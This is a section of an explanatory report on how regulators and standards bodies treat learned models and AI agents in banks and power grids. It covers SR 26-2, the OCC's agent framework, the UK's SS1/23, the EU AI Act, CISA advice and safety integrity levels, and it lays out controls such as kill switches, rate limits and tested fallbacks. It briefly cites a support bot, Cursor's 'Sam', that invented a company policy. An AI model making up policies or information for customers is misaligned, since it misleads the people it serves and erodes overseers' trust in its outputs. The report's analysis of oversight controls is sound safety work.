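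Customer service provides the clearest examples. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had put customers through automated processes without enough testing, and that others had not adapted their monitoring when their systems changed. One firm did better by keeping a current list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned against relying heavily on untested language models to spot such signs. If a model misses a vulnerable customer, it also fails to refer them to the human adviser who is meant to be the fallback.

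The FCA's findings show that these weaknesses exist and what they lead to, but they refer to "some firms" without giving numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the weaknesses affect 5% of firms or half.

The survey and the review have more similar findings on monitoring. In the survey, firms reported controls on data before deployment more often than continuing monitoring and review afterwards. This is a serious weakness, because distribution shift mostly appears after deployment. The industry seems to recognise this imbalance. At Bank of England meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records suggestions to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits around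 the whole system. The survey results suggest that many firms have not yet built the monitoring this would require.

### Untested fallbacks

The published results of these surveys and reviews mostly record whether an organisation has a tool, a policy or a person in charge. They include none of the three numbers needed for the earlier formula for a monitored system's failure rate: how often the model fails, what share of those failures the monitor catches and how often the fallback then fails.

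The third number, the fallback's failure rate, may matter most, and NERC's survey is a reason to worry about it. In the earlier example, the fallback failed once in 200 decisions and the whole system failed about 5.5 times in 100,000. Suppose instead that the fallback is an operator, and that 28% of operators fail because they don't know what to do. With the same model and monitor, the system would fail about 32 times in 100,000, nearly six times as often. Agreeing with a survey statement is not the same as failing in an emergency, so the real figure could be much better or worse, and only a rehearsal would show which.

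A regulator could ask when an organisation last ran a decision process without its model, how long the switch took, how much of the normal work it completed and how many errors it made. These questions are harder to answer with a policy document. The service desk in the earlier example could truthfully report that it has trained staff ready to take over from its agent. But about 1,000 customers contact the desk each hour and its 15 staff can serve only 90 of them, so about 910 would get no answer in the first hour without the agent.

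## Regulations and technical standards

Regulators and standards bodies specify which controls they consider adequate for a learned model. An organisation can use their publications to predict what an examiner will ask for, but complying with them doesn't show that its system is reliable. Most of the publications that now deal with AI in banks and grids are advisory, so ignoring them is not illegal in itself. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, whose strictest requirements do not apply until December 2027.

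### Which systems US bank supervisors treat as models

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise US banks at federal level. In April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. Model risk is the possibility of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The regulators expect the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

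The regulators define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software don't count if no such theory underlies their design or use. A deterministic procedure can still be a model if it applies such a theory, as historical simulation of value-at-risk does. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

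The guidance doesn't cover a fixed rule in a lender's code, such as one that declines anyone who missed a payment in the past year. It would apply if the lender replaced that rule with a tree ensemble that estimates the chance of default, but not if the replacement were a language model that reads each application and decides. A lender that already uses a tree ensemble could therefore leave the guidance's scope by switching to a language model, although the new system would be harder to test.

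The guidance partly covers mixed systems. If a language model reads payslips and passes the income figures to a tree ensemble, only the ensemble counts as a model. But the regulators count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so the bank should still check how often the language model misreads a payslip.

The regulators still expect a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. They can also act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. US lending law also requires a lender to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whatever technology it used to make the decision.

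SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. It is also looser in some respects than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing can vary with the model and its use.

### Validation, monitoring and effective challenge

Validation is the work of finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. Suppose a lender has fitted a tree ensemble to past loans and predicts that 4% of the borrowers it approves will default. Under the guidance, validation has three parts:

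1. **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, generally before its first use. Nobody can compare thousands of decision trees with economic theory one by one, so the guidance accepts other evidence, such as measures of which inputs drive the predictions or a comparison with another model.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with results. On 10,000 loans, it would expect 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely push the number above about 440, so 520 defaults would suggest that the model is wrong or that conditions have changed.
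3. **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether its products, customers or markets have changed since it built the model. If students rise from 5% of applicants to 20%, the bank can investigate before any of them default.

If performance worsens, the bank may refit the model, rebuild it or add an overlay. In an urgent case, it may also use a model before validation if it restricts the model's use or monitors it more closely.

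Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. A validator who discovers the 520 defaults but can't persuade managers to tighten lending has not provided effective challenge. The Zillow employee who noticed the company's high acceptance rate seems to have been in a similar position.

The regulators also ask banks to consider the risk of all their models together, including the risk that models relying on the same data fail together. When a bank buys a model from a supplier, it should learn about the model's design and data and compare its results with actual outcomes, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Most UK firms in the 2026 survey relied on supplier assurances, which is a lower standard.

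Much of this could also apply to a refund agent. A bank can compare the agent's refunds with what its policy required, and monitor changes in customers' requests. But a supplier can update a language model between validations, and the model's answers can vary between runs. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks validation at a single point in time may therefore be insufficient.

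### The OCC's framework for generative AI

When the regulators published SR 26-2, they said they would soon request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have issued that request. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

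On 4 November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners (OCC (2026)). It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

SR 26-2 sorts systems by technology, but the OCC's framework sorts them mainly by what could go wrong. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Deterministic software can therefore be rated riskier than a language model. Examiners may consider seven factors, including whether an action can be reversed and how much the system does on its own. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four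 tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages initiated by agents in the second.

The suggested controls resemble the hard limits and fallbacks described under design analysis. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists minimal permissions, rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallbacks. For an agent that refunds bank fees, these might work as follows:

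| Control | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | The agent can refund fees of up to $100 but can't make other payments |
| Rate limit | It can issue no more than 500 refunds a day |
| Circuit breaker | Code stops all refunds if the hourly total reaches three times its usual level |
| Kill switch | Staff can stop the agent at any moment |
| Tested fallback | Staff take over the queue in a planned exercise several times a year |

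The OCC also wants banks to plan for agents that keep running while doing the wrong thing. An ordinary outage check would miss this kind of failure. Knight Capital's program, for example, stayed online while it sent millions of unwanted orders. Monitoring should cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

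Human review is of little use if reviewers lack time or authority. Someone who approves 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. An examiner who asked only whether a person approves every payment would miss how little time the reviewer has.

The framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State regulators published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report, says that all three federal regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down. A bank can therefore expect such questions even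 about a system that SR 26-2 does not cover.

### The UK's broader definition

The UK's main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's regulatory arm. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

The PRA's definition of a model covers qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so it can include a language model that recommends approving a loan. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions. A UK bank that replaced such rules with a language model would therefore find it harder to argue that neither system needed these controls. SS1/23 calls for banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk and to control overlays and other adjustments.

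The PRA expects banks to meet its supervisory statements even though they aren't statutes, whereas the US regulators have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. The UK scope is broader, but that doesn't solve the problem of validating generative AI, which participants raised at the Bank of England's meetings with banks and insurers.

### The dispute over flexible guidance

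Banks had asked for clearer US guidance before the regulators revised it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) argued that the existing guidance was nearly 15 years old but still an effective foundation, and that clarifying it would reduce barriers to adopting AI. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the exclusion of generative AI should remove uncertainty and encourage innovation. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other kinds of risk management to support the adoption of generative AI.

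An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the regulators removed the framework without replacing it. Its main concern is agents that work in chains, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, a validator and performance thresholds. In a chain, however, one agent might misread a customer's income, a second calculate a loan from that figure and a third pay out the money. The owners of the second and third agents could then say that their agents worked correctly on the input they received, and the first agent's error may be the hardest to notice.

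Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks of generative AI despite the lack of definitive guidance. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that AI developers struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable" (CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

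The industry's argument is most convincing for detailed test methods. If regulators had written a test for agents in 2024, it would probably be out of date for the models of 2026, as the original τ-bench tasks are. But some requirements, such as keeping a list of agents, capping their payments and rehearsing the fallback, don't go out of date when models improve. The OCC described such controls less than seven months after it joined the other regulators in excluding generative AI as too new. The regulators could have included a short list of these controls in April.

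### The EU AI Act and credit

The AI Act is law throughout the EU, and companies that breach its requirements for high-risk systems can face fines. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. It sets no maximum error rate, so a lender can't use it to determine how accurate a credit model has to be.

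These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields that include access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical details. If a provider follows the finished standards, its system will be presumed to comply (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026)).

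The Act also exempts most systems in use before the deadline until their design changes significantly. A lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for some time. If it refits the model every month, it may have to argue that each new version keeps the same design.

Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud or assess only companies are not. The table compares how the three sets of rules treat a decision on a loan to an individual.

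| What decides on the loan | US guidance (SR 26-2) | UK statement (SS1/23) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules with no statistical basis | Outside its scope | Usually not a model, but similar controls may be needed | Not an AI system if people wrote all the rules |
| A tree ensemble fitted to past loans | Model | Model | High-risk |
| A language model or agent | Outside its scope | Probably a model | High-risk |

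A shop's refund agent is normally not high-risk under the Act, but its provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This rule would cover a support bot like Cursor's "Sam" but would not have stopped it from inventing a policy. A company's liability for such statements comes from other law, as in the Air Canada case.

### Whether a load forecast is a safety component

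The Act's high-risk category covers AI that serves as a "safety component" in managing and operating the electricity supply. Addleshaw Goddard lists the other areas in this category as water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give its interpretation of the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

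McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports two of the Commission's examples of high-risk AI in electricity: AI for surveillance and protection of a site's perimeter, and AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions, such as load distribution and grid stability.

An ordinary load forecast is probably not a safety component under the Act. The preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits that description. A load forecast doesn't fit well, because operators need it for everyday scheduling and it affects safety only through later decisions about plants and reserves.

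Forecasting software might still count as a safety component, because the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and a forecast that is far too low in an ice storm could contribute to a blackout. This argument would be stronger for software that uses the forecast to disconnect customers automatically. Having a person approve the disconnections would not change the classification because, according to Cuatrecasas, the Commission considers that a system can be high-risk even with human involvement.

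If this reading is right, a learned monitor that protects the grid may face stricter requirements than the learned forecaster whose errors it is meant to catch. Neither set of requirements would apply to a fixed limit written in code, because software that only carries out rules written by people isn't AI under the Act. Utilities would then have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep their safeguards simple.

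### Advice for grid operators

The fullest advice on AI in operational technology is the December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight other agencies. It advises against using language models for safety decisions and recommends that any process using AI be able to fall back to traditional automation or manual control. It also recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to the non-AI system.

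The agencies leave each operator to define unacceptable performance and don't suggest a figure, such as the 4% weekly error in the earlier load-forecasting example. Their advice also makes it harder for a utility to save money by retiring its old software, because it can't revert to a program that nobody maintains.

Several other recommendations deal with preventing and handling failures. Operators' incident plans should cover how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Staff should be trained to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings. Contracts should let the operator turn off AI features and require suppliers to report signs that their AI can give improper advice. New systems should be tested on separate equipment and in realistic non-production trials before they go live.

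All of this is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety certification requirements for critical infrastructure, and that international AI standards are mostly suited to office systems.

US grid operators must follow reliability standards that NERC writes and FERC approves. These mostly require a result, whatever technology produces it. For example, a standard that took effect in 2018 requires a monitor that notifies control-room staff when their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning in 2003. The requirement works equally well for written code and learned models because it concerns what staff need to know and doesn't depend on how the software reaches its output.

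NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing more specific advice. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out plans in April for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, and asked industry and researchers for comments. Their concept note covers the need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation (losing performance gradually rather than all at once) and fail-safe operation. Its examples include robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers and plant monitors that detect conditions outside "verified regions of validity", much like a check on a model's operating range.

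The concept note lists common definitions among the profile's aims, and "deterministic behaviour" will need a careful one. If the profile required only repeatable outputs, a neural network with fixed weights could comply even if its forecasts were badly wrong. A requirement that engineers can predict and check the response to every permitted input would exclude most neural networks, but not the written limits around them.

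### Safety integrity levels and AI

Functional safety standards cover equipment whose failure could injure people, such as a system that shuts down a turbine before it spins too fast. The most general is IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. It is voluntary, but customers and regulators often require it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set limits on dangerous failures.

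| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The fallback in the earlier worked example failed 1 time in 200, which is within the range for SIL 2. After years without use, its failure rate rose to 1 in 20, which meets only SIL 1. A fallback therefore needs periodic tests to keep its level as well as to reach it.

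A system needs more than a low enough failure rate to earn a level. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or sensor will wear out, but software faults are much harder to estimate because of the limits of statistical testing. For software, the standard instead prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels, such as detailed specifications, reviews and, for the highest levels, formal methods. These methods depend on tracing each part of the program to a requirement, which engineers can't do for a neural network's weights.

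The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little direct guidance on AI. Its list of software design techniques marks the use of AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. This entry covers only that narrow use and predates modern deep learning, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI in safety systems. Engineers may also depart from the recommendation if they document their justification. The larger obstacle is that there is no accepted way to show that a learned model meets the standard's other requirements.

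ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, addressed this problem in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology that existing standards don't fully fit, but for which engineers can identify other methods that provide enough evidence.
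- Class III covers technology for which no such methods are known.

The report separately classifies how a system uses AI. At one extreme, the AI makes decisions within a safety function, such as when to shut down a turbine. At the other, the AI is isolated so that it can't affect the safety function. The Simplex architecture is designed to come close to this second arrangement. The AI's class then matters much less, because the safety case depends on the verified backup and its isolation from the AI.

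TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements, guidance and worked examples, but its three parts were still drafts in 2025. Without such a specification, a manufacturer that wants to use a neural network inside a safety function has to persuade an assessor case by case, and most will find it easier to use conventional code for that function.
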